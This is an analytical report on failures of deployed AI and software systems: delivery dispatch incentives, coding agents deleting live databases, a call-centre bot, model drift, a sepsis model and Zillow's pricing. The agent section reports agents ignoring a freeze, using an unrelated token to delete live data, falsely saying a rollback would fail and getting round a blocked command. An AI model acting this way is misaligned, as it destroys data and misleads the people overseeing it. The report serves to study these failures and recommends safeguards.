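Waiting can make sense for a driver even when it is bad for the customer. In a simple example, each delivery pays $8 and takes 20 minutes there and back, so a driver who makes two separate trips earns $16 in 40 minutes, or $24 an hour. If the driver sees that a second pizza, for a customer near the first, will be ready in 10 minutes, the driver can wait and deliver both on one 26-minute trip. The driver then earns $16 in 36 minutes, including the wait, or almost $27 an hour. The driver earns more per hour by waiting than by making separate trips as long as the wait is less than 14 minutes.

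The first customer's pizza arrives 10 minutes later and colder, but the driver loses little because the customer has already set the tip. Previously, the driver didn't know whether the next order would be ready in five minutes or forty, so leaving at once was usually better.

Combining orders can help when drivers are scarce. The second customer may get their pizza sooner, and the driver makes two deliveries in 36 minutes instead of 40. A restaurant might choose to combine some orders itself and limit how long a finished pizza may wait. In Chaac's account, the problem was that the decision passed to people who earned more by waiting and didn't bear the loss if the restaurant lost customers.

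By entering each order on the tablet only when it was ready, the manager kept drivers from planning around the orders still to come. This task probably looked like clerical work that software could do better. In Leveson's accident model, however, the manager was a controller, and removing the tablet removed a control action. An analyst who drew the control structure before launch would have had to ask who would now decide when a driver left, and what that person wanted.

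An ordinary acceptance test would probably have missed this, because it would check only that Dragontail sent DoorDash the right information at the right time. Drivers change their behaviour only after they have the information and learn how to profit from it. A better test would connect a few restaurants for several weeks and measure how long finished orders waited on the counter. If the wait increased, Pizza Hut could try hiding tips and upcoming orders from drivers before deciding whether to abandon the whole system.

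The same thing can happen wherever outsiders can see or work out what an AI system is doing. If an AI purchasing agent accepts any price rise below 5% without asking a person, its suppliers may eventually notice and start asking for 4.9%. Testing the agent on past invoices would not reveal this problem, because the suppliers set those prices before they knew the rule.

### Who could switch it off

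Chaac says it could not go back to the tablet because Pizza Hut required its franchisees to use Dragontail. In *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026), Chaac Pizza Northeast accepts that the franchise agreement gave Pizza Hut discretion to change its standards. But it argues that Pizza Hut breached a duty to use reasonable business judgment when it changed those standards and the technology it required. According to Food On Demand, the petition calls the damage "predictable". Chaac also accuses Pizza Hut of providing too little training, ignoring requests for support and disregarding the fall in sales and customer satisfaction.

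So the franchisor had the authority to stop the system, while the restaurant owners were losing most of the money. Franchisors typically collect a percentage of each restaurant's sales. If that share is 6% and a restaurant's sales fall by $100,000, the franchisor loses $6,000. If the restaurant saves $60,000 on ingredients and other costs, its owner loses the remaining $34,000, almost six times as much as the franchisor.

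A franchisor may gain from a system that ruins one franchisee. If Dragontail raised annual sales by $10,000 at each of 900 other restaurants and cut them by $50,000 at each of Chaac's 111, total sales would still rise by about $3.5 million. Headquarters would see a success if it looked only at the total. Chaac's complete reliance on DoorDash might make it an exception that would not show up in a national average.

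Pizza Hut could reasonably object to letting every franchisee opt out. It would have to maintain two systems, and franchisees might reject useful changes because they were inconvenient at first. A contract could avoid most of these problems by setting a narrow condition in advance. For example, it could let a restaurant go back to releasing orders manually if more than 20% of its deliveries took over 45 minutes for two weeks in a row. Pizza Hut would keep its authority over the system, and franchisees could get relief without suing.

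Starbucks, by contrast, operated the stores itself, so the company that chose the counting tool also paid for the wasted time and lost sales. It withdrew the tool within nine months, while Chaac says that its own decline lasted almost two years. Two cases are not enough to establish that ownership caused the difference in speed, particularly as Chaac's account is disputed and a counting tool is much easier to remove than a system that runs the kitchen.

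### How much is particular to AI

Conventional software can also cause stock shortages. Asda, a British supermarket chain, spent several years replacing the computer systems it had shared with its former owner, Walmart, mostly with ordinary business software for jobs such as tracking and ordering stock. During the last stage in 2025, products were missing from shops and online orders, and Asda blamed the disruption for a fall in sales.

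Asda's problems had a lot in common with Starbucks'. Both retailers changed how they handled stock across many open stores, using new software that had to exchange data with their other systems. For either kind of system, it would be sensible to roll out more slowly, run a trial during a busy season and have a tested way to return to the old system. An unreliable Wi-Fi connection would interrupt a conventional stock program just as easily as it interrupted NomadGo's.

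The recognition errors are more specific to AI. If a conventional program subtracts a delivery instead of adding it, engineers can usually reproduce the mistake, correct the code and expect the fix to last. A vision model may count a carton correctly on one shelf and miss it on another because the lighting differs, and a new carton design can make it less accurate even if the software hasn't changed. The deployer therefore has to decide how many errors it will accept and keep measuring them. Forecasting models need similar monitoring because they can also become less accurate while their code stays the same.

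Dragontail's alleged failure depends much less on AI. Pizza Hut could have caused the same behaviour with a simple program that copied the kitchen's order list to DoorDash. Better predictions of when each pizza would be ready might make the problem worse, because they would help drivers judge whether the next order was worth waiting for. Pizza Hut would have to fix the problem by changing what drivers can see, paying them differently, or giving restaurant managers back control over when an order is released, rather than by retraining the model.

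## Company accounts: AI agents in live software, and a call centre

An AI agent can make damaging changes itself, unlike a wrong stock count, which does no harm until somebody orders from it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted live software or data in four incidents that became public in unusual detail. In three of them, the main account comes from the person whose data was deleted. The fourth happened inside Amazon, and unnamed employees and the company explain it differently.

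| | Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Help build software in a trial of the agent | Resolve an issue in a live system | Delete duplicate cloud equipment | Routine work on a test copy |
| Obstacle | Empty database results, by the agent's own account | Not public | Some duplicates would not delete | Login details that did not match |
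| Permission used | Access to the live database during development | An engineer's access, broader than Amazon expected | The owner's access, with permission requests switched off | A key from an unrelated file |
| Damage | Records of over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | A 13-hour outage, according to employees | The whole course platform and its visible backups | The live database and its visible backups |
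| Recovery | The user restored the data | Service resumed; method not public | The host restored the data after 24 hours | The host restored the data within six days |
| Change afterwards | Separate development and live databases | Peer review for access to live systems | The owner runs all commands; independent backups | A 48-hour delay before deletion |

### A freeze that no software enforced

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which prohibited changes to the live system. Fortune reported, largely from Lemkin's posts at the time, that the agent deleted live records anyway.

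The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced better rollback, a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. The separation is the strongest of these measures because an agent that can reach only a development copy can't alter or delete customers' live records, even if it ignores a freeze.

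### Amazon and the Financial Times

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a system that customers use. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives their account alongside Amazon's reply. The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS normally requires it.

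Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It said the outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem.

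The two explanations are compatible, since misconfigured access made the deletion possible and Kiro carried it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the system, but a person might not have done so. To show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers and agents with similar access delete live systems while doing similar work. The company says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has not published such a comparison.

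AWS responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems and by training staff. The review rule is consistent with either an engineer's mistake or an agent's, since a second reviewer can catch both, though The Decoder finds AWS's response hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the problem was simply user error.

Sources disagree about a second outage. Several employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, was involved in an earlier incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, places both outages in December. Only the Kiro outage has a firm date, and Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, puts the other one earlier.

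AWS wrote an internal post-mortem but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The post-mortem could show what the engineer asked Kiro to do, and whether anyone saw the plan to delete the environment before Kiro carried it out.

### Outages in Amazon's shop

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. One of them left shoppers unable to check out or see prices or account information for six hours, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. An outage on 2 March showed customers wrong delivery times and reportedly lost Amazon 120,000 orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

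An internal document at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. They may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding or correct an unsupported one, and the two versions alone don't show which.

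Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Pan and colleagues had described almost the same failure in their fictional maintenance assistant, which presented an old procedure as current. Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Restricting what the AI tool could change would not have helped, because a person made the change.

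Press reports and Amazon also disagree about what the company did next. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technology, told staff that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools. The Safety Mag describes 90 days of extra approvals and documentation for changes to critical systems. Those approvals would be consistent with Amazon's denial if they applied whether or not anyone used AI.

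Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs and a frequent critic of the company, finds Amazon's reaction more notable than the outages. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026), he points out that AWS normally handles an outage with a terse notice, yet Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks once AI was mentioned. The rebuttals are good evidence that Amazon worries about the reputation of AI tools, which it sells, but weak evidence about the outages themselves, because a company would also object to an inaccurate report.

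### Saving $5 to $10 a month

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and related subjects. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, to move a new project's website to AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, he recalls that the agent advised him to keep the new project separate from the infrastructure that ran his courses. He combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

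Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment such as servers and databases. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing the equipment it manages, and it plans to build anything that is missing from the list. Grigorev had changed laptops and left the file on the old one. The deletion then took four steps:

1. Without the file, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new equipment and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
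2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it, so Terraform's list now described the live course platform.
4. The agent could not remove some duplicates individually, and proposed a command that deletes everything on Terraform's list. Grigorev thought the list contained only duplicates and let the command run.

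The agent deleted the database, the servers and the network that connected them. Grigorev found out when his course website stopped loading.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he told the agent not to touch live equipment and to show him what it would delete first. But he was running it in a mode that skips permission requests. When it planned to create about a hundred pieces of equipment instead of five or six, it started before he could finish thinking about the number.

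Grigorev saw the final command and approved it, but his approval failed as a safeguard because he was wrong about what the command would delete. Leveson would call this a faulty process model. Terraform can list everything it is about to remove, and if Grigorev had read that list, he would have seen the live database on it.

His two accounts also differ in small ways. In the first, the agent says that it cannot delete the remaining items and that Terraform would be cleaner. In the interview, it says that deleting them one by one is boring. Grigorev probably reconstructed the exchange from memory at least once, so the general sequence is more reliable than the agent's exact words.

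The automatic backups had disappeared with the database. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. OECD's incident register entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, reports the data loss but not the recovery.

### A key left in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday, 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task on a test copy of that software when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage, that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the deletion in *An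 AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted the next day.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes one program to give commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete storage. Railway's software did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

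PocketOS also lost its visible backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Reports disagree about how much PocketOS lost, mostly because they describe different days. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet say whether it could recover the data. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* likewise describes a partial restoration with significant gaps. Railway later recovered the database from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere, and says PocketOS got all its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib,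 2026) reports that Crane had also said by 30 April that the data was back. The data loss was therefore temporary, but the rental companies still had a chaotic weekend.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. These tokens limit which projects a program can reach, whereas Crane wanted one that could only manage web addresses. A token for the live project alone would have protected Railway's other projects, but it might still have let the agent delete the live volume.

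### Why an instruction does not restrict an agent

In at least three of the four incidents, somebody had told the agent to be careful. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Grigorev had ruled out live equipment, and Crane's project had written safety rules. These instructions did not change what the agents were technically able to do.

A coding agent usually runs under the account of the person who started it, unless somebody sets up a separate account with narrower permissions. It can open any file that person can open and use any passwords or tokens stored there. An engineer may need wide access for emergencies, and an agent the engineer starts to tidy up a test copy gets the same access without needing it.

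An instruction such as "never delete live data" is part of the language model's input, and it makes the model less likely to issue a deletion command. But the instruction does not reach the hosting company's server, which receives a command and a token and runs the command if the token is valid. Abdelwahab confirms that Railway's server handled the agent's request just as it would have handled one from an ordinary automated program.

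Even an instruction that an agent almost always follows may not be enough for a busy company. If the agent ignores it in one task out of 10,000 and the company runs 500 tasks a day, the company can expect a forbidden command about every 20 days. If the agent has no token that reaches the live database, that command will fail whenever the agent tries it.

Blocking particular commands is less reliable than restricting access. Grigorev told Rootly he had read a post in which someone blocked an agent from using the standard command for deleting files. The agent wrote a short program that deleted them another way. The account is secondhand, but there are many ways to delete a file, and any filter would have to block all of them.

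Grigorev thinks a larger team should keep development and live systems in different cloud accounts, but considers that excessive for one person. He now keeps his two projects apart in Terraform, has turned on deletion protection, and runs every command himself. Running the commands himself takes up some of the time the agent saved him, and it works as a safeguard only if he reads each plan properly. An agent with its own restricted account could keep working at full speed on anything it could access.

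Limiting an agent's permissions also gives less protection when its task requires dangerous access. An agent that removes old databases, for example, must be able to delete them. A delay before deletions become permanent helps in such cases. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion requests sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

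### Backups behind the same key

Grigorev and Crane both believed they had recent backups. A backup stored beside the original may help if someone damages a few records, but not if a command deletes the original and its backups together. Both recovered because the hosting company kept a copy that their own accounts, and therefore the agent, could not reach, though neither had planned to rely on it.

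The age of an independent backup determines how much data is lost, and Crane's was three months old. If PocketOS had taken 200 bookings a day, restoring that backup would have left about 18,000 missing. A nightly backup under a separate login would have limited the loss to one day's bookings, or 200.

A backup can also fail to restore. Grigorev admitted that he had never fully tested his. Every night, a program now builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data. The test uses some storage and 20 to 30 minutes of computer time. He also exports copies to storage that Terraform does not manage, so that deleting the database no longer deletes every backup.

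### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as the agent "on the record". Replit's agent had similarly told Lemkin that it panicked when database queries came back empty.

A language model writes such an answer as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. By then the conversation contains the safety rules, the deletion command, the damage and an angry question, so an apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever produced the original command. The model has no record of its earlier internal computation to consult. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can also tend to write what will appease the user.

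The PocketOS agent may even have confessed to too much. Its confession quotes two instructions, one never to guess and the other not to run destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume plainly went against the purpose of the git rule, but it is not a git command, so the rule's text covers the case less directly than the confession suggests.

Parts of an agent's confession can still be useful as leads. If the agent writes that it never opened the hosting company's documentation, an investigator can check this against the log of pages and files it opened, but has no way to check its claim that it "guessed" or "panicked". Replit's agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, a much easier question than why the agent had deleted it.

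An experiment would be better evidence of the cause than the agent's own explanation. Engineers could copy the setup with invented data and give the agent the same task 200 times, then remove the mismatched login details or reword the safety rule and run it another 200 times. If deletions fell from 20 to 2, that would suggest that the detail they changed had helped trigger them.

### Who tells these stories

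Most of these authors had something to gain or protect. Crane wrote while his customers were stranded, and had contacted lawyers. Railway's reply recommends its own newer tools for agents, which it describes as safe. Amazon was defending its engineers' systems and a product it sells.

A statement deserves more weight when it embarrasses the person or company that made it. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, blamed himself for a Terraform disaster. Masad accepted that Replit's agent should never have been able to delete live data, and Railway admitted that its website had a delay that its API lacked. By these accounts, the agents had more access, or faster access, than their tasks needed.

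None of the accounts includes the number of tasks that went well, so they don't provide a failure rate. Four disasters would be one in 10,000 if agents had done 40,000 similar tasks, but one in 10 million if they had done 40 million. The accounts also omit near misses, such as when an engineer rejects a deletion that an agent proposes. Grigorev's agent gave him good advice about keeping his projects apart, but the public knows about it only because he ignored it and lost his database for a day. People deleted live databases long before AI agents existed, so even a reliable failure rate for agents would need to be compared with a similar rate for engineers.

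### Forty-five jobs and a voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's fallback was its human staff, and in July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls to staff by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

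In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant and that the 45 jobs were not redundant. Unlike the union, which wanted to save the jobs, the bank had no interest in conceding the mistake, so its admission is strong evidence that it had decided too early. The admission doesn't show that the bot worked badly, because a bot can answer thousands of calls correctly and still replace fewer people than managers expect.

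The bank's own figure casts doubt on whether the bot had replaced the work of 45 people. For 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 each, or nine per working day. If one employee can handle 50 calls a day, the bot had saved the work of eight people. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, or have expected the bot to take over more calls later, but it is worth confirming such an expectation before the staff leave.

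Counting calls may also exaggerate the saving. A voice bot is likely to take the simplest calls, such as questions about opening hours, and leave staff with disputed payments and distressed customers. Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls a week, of which 2,000 take two minutes and the rest take eight. If the bot handles all the two-minute calls, staff answer 20% fewer calls but save only about 6% of their time on the phone. Customers who give up on the bot and ring back add to the staff's work.

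A call centre can test this by running the bot for several months while keeping its full staff, including through a busy period, and measuring the total time employees spend on calls, how long customers wait and how many call back. If the workload stays lower, the centre can leave vacancies unfilled before it dismisses anyone. A company can often switch off a bot within minutes, but to replace 45 experienced employees it has to recruit and train people while still answering calls.

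## Measurements of deployed models: how performance declines unnoticed

A forecasting model can get worse for months without an obvious incident because it still produces plausible numbers, whereas the owner of a deleted database usually finds out within hours. Case reports are written only after someone notices a problem, so studies that compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes are a better guide to unnoticed decline. The most detailed of these studies come from hospitals, airports and financial markets rather than warehouses or power grids.

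A model that drifts may have passed its acceptance tests because it worked properly at the time. Other systems have errors from the start, such as the one that doubled Starbucks' milk counts because of reflections.

### Changes in the inputs and in the relation

Suppose a warehouse uses a model to predict y, the number of units of a product it will sell before the next delivery arrives. One of the model's inputs, x, is the supplier's delivery time.

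If the warehouse starts buying more from distant suppliers, long delivery times become more common, so P(x), the probability of each input, changes. Customers still buy as much during a twelve-day wait for stock as they did before. The model may perform well or badly, depending on how many long waits its training data contained.

P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the input, changes if a competing shop closes nearby and customers buy 25% more each day. Delivery times stay the same, but customers now buy more during a twelve-day wait. Where the model predicts sales of 100 units, customers now want 125.

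A deployer can see a model's inputs immediately but has to wait for the outcomes. Monitoring only the inputs can give early warning when they change, but it cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes if the inputs themselves stay the same.

### An alarm that watches the inputs

One common alarm of this kind is the population stability index. The deployer sorts an input's values into bins and compares each bin's expected share, e, with its actual share, a. The index is the sum over all bins of (a − e) ln(a/e). Each term is positive or zero, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. By convention, an index of 0.25 or more counts as a large change.

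If the warehouse buys more from distant suppliers, its delivery times might change as follows:

| Delivery time | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 3 days | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.102 |
| 4 to 7 days | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 days or more | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.139 |
| Index | | | 0.241 |

The share of slow deliveries has doubled, but the index of 0.24 is just under the alarm threshold. If one more order in every hundred had moved from the fastest bin to the slowest, the index would be about 0.27 and the alarm would go off. The index also depends on the choice of bins. If the deployer had combined the two slower bins, the same orders would give an index of only 0.17.

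When the competing shop closes, the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. Every a equals its e, so the index is zero even though the forecasts are 20% too low. The index can also set off an alarm when slow deliveries become more common, even if the model predicts slow and fast deliveries equally accurately and so loses no accuracy. A high index is a reason to check the model, but the index does not measure accuracy.

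### From forecast error to empty shelves

The harm from drift depends on how people use the prediction. Suppose the warehouse stocks as many units as the model predicts, plus a safety stock of 165 in case customers want more. The forecast errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 units. The safety stock is 1.65 standard deviations, enough to cover demand in 95% of reorder cycles. If drift raises the standard deviation to 150, the same 165 units are only 1.1 standard deviations and cover demand in about 86% of cycles.

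| Forecast errors | Cycles covered | Average shortage per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right on average, standard deviation 100 | 95% | 2 units |
| Right on average, standard deviation 150 | 86% | 10 units |
| 50 units too low on average, standard deviation 100 | 87% | 6 units |

The wider errors make shortages almost three times as frequent and also larger, so the warehouse runs short of about five times as many units. Forecasts that are 50 units too low on average cause shortages almost as often as the wider errors do, even though they are no more scattered than before. The warehouse could respond to the wider errors by raising its safety stock by half, to about 248 units, but it would have to pay to store the extra units.

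A manager watching one product could easily miss the decline. Even with the wider errors, there is a 23% chance of ten cycles without a shortage, and about a 60% chance of no more than one. Across 1,000 products with weekly cycles, the decline would be obvious, because weekly shortages would rise from about 50 to 136. But if it affected only 50 of those products, the total would rise to about 54, well within normal weekly variation. Forecast errors give earlier warning than shortages because every cycle produces an error, while few produce a shortage.

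### How models age in simulated use

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how accuracy changes as models age. They used 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays at US airports, 11 on share prices, four on waiting times at hospital clinics and two on the weather in Basel. They applied four standard types of model to each, giving 128 model-dataset pairs. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later period. They divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training.

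Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the pairs. Vela and colleagues had chosen data without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first. In part of their analysis, they counted a model as still accurate if its mean squared error was less than double the original. The warehouse's model would fail that test, because a rise in the standard deviation from 100 to 150 multiplies the mean squared error by 2.25.

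Some models became less accurate gradually, while others failed suddenly. One neural network failed after a year of accurate predictions, though a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases, the typical error remained fairly low but the gap between good and bad predictions widened, which the average error would not show. Errors on some airport and hospital data rose and fell over the year, although the original data showed no seasonal pattern. A three-month trial may therefore be a poor guide to a model's accuracy during the rest of the year.

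The 91% figure is not a failure rate for deployed models. It does not measure the size of the decline, and a slight rise in error may be harmless. Most of the 32 datasets concern airports or shares, and they are not all independent tests, because one storm can delay flights at several airports and one market crash can affect many shares. Nobody acted on the predictions, whereas in real operations the decisions people make from predictions can change the data.

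Vela and colleagues believe that the causes of ageing should be corrected in the models, not in the data. They point out that some models stayed accurate while the data drifted, and others failed while the data looked steady. This is good evidence that an alarm on the inputs cannot reliably show when to retrain. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because steady-looking data can hide a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as happened with the delivery times when the competing shop closed. A linear model might stay accurate after such a change because it depends on a part of the relation that stayed the same.

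Retraining a model requires recent outcomes and a rule for when to retrain, and it can make the model worse. Vela and colleagues note that many high-risk industries, such as healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

### A sepsis model that may never have fitted

Epic Systems, which supplies software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Physiological Data Integration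 and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its positive predictions were right.

Drift is one possible explanation, because Epic developed the model on data from 2013 to 2015 and the Michigan patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019, according to Healthcare Innovation. But a single test cannot show whether the model got worse over time or fit Michigan's patients poorly from the start. Epic's data came from three health systems, whose patients may have differed from Michigan's. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the research team who accepted Epic's analysis given its definition of sepsis, but considered that definition, which was based on billing codes, imprecise. Healthcare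 IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that doctors and nurses could reduce false alarms by using a higher alert threshold. A higher threshold would also miss more cases.

Another study led by Andrew Wong provided better evidence on this question five years later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's original model with its successor on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Only the new model triggered alerts, while the old one ran in the background. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites. It therefore scored at least 0.65 at Michigan, one of the sites, compared with 0.63 in the first study, whose patients were treated more than five years earlier. The studies selected patients differently,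 so the small improvement means little. But there is no sign that the model had become much worse at ranking patients, which suggests that its weakness in 2018 and 2019 came more from a poor fit than from ageing.

Other tests suggest that performance varied by site. The original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so it did worse than chance (0.5) in at least one of them.

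The second version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 after tuning on each site's own records, but sites still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Even with the right local threshold, there were roughly three to seven false alarms for every real case.

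The comparison began as soon as each site installed the second version, and it does not track how that version's performance changes over time. An old model can also stay in use for years. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan test and almost three years after the second version's release.

### Zillow's bet on house prices

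In 2018 the American property website Zillow began buying houses for cash, renovating them and reselling them through its Zillow Offers business. The plan depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead, according to a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire. Zillow aimed to keep its average result within two percentage points of breaking even.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote off about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it would buy in the fourth quarter. Zillow had paused new purchases in October but still had to complete those already under contract.

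Chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He told analysts that the result per home had fallen by about 12 percentage points since the second quarter, to an expected loss of 5% to 7%, according to RealTrends (2021).

The pandemic is an obvious cause. Zillow's letter describes a temporary freeze in the housing market, followed by an unprecedented rise in prices. The relation between a house's features and its price changed, so a house with the same features in the same street could sell for a very different price six months later. "COVID broke our models", said Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data company Zonda, in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. Fortune (2022) reports analysts' view that Zillow's algorithm was performing poorly by the spring of 2021, and that the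 company began to overpay because it believed its own inflated numbers. Office closures in 2020 posed a similar problem for electricity forecasts, because a cold Monday no longer meant that offices needed heating.

### The model or the business

Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers more than its model. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises their allegations without ruling on them. They allege that Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month and was falling behind its competitors. It started Project Ketchup, in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Their complaint, published by the law firm KTMC (2026), alleges that Zillow had decided the model was pricing homes too low and causing it to miss its targets. According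 to an earlier court document, published by Shearman (2022), a programme launched in some markets in February 2021 also removed the pricing expert from the initial offer.

Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the changes as manual adjustments meant to make the algorithm more accurate. In August 2026, the company was still asking the US Supreme Court to review a ruling that lets the investors sue as a group. The case concerns what Zillow told investors, so even a final judgment may not settle whether the model or the business was at fault.

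An analyst could use Zillow's records to separate the two explanations. Suppose the model predicts that a house will bring in $420,000 after costs and recommends an offer of $400,000. A manager adds 7%, so Zillow pays $428,000. If the house brings in $420,000, Zillow loses $8,000 even though the forecast was perfect. If Zillow had instead paid $400,000 and the house had brought in only $380,000, the $20,000 loss would have come entirely from the forecast. The analyst can measure the model's error by comparing the sale price after costs with the original forecast, and the effect of the override by comparing the price paid with the recommended offer.

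Both may have contributed. A model trained on years of slower price growth tends to price houses too low when the market rises quickly, so managers may have had good reason to raise its offers. If they kept the increase after growth slowed, the company would have overpaid. Such an override can change the system's output as much as a new model would, so a deployer should test it before use and set a date for removing it.

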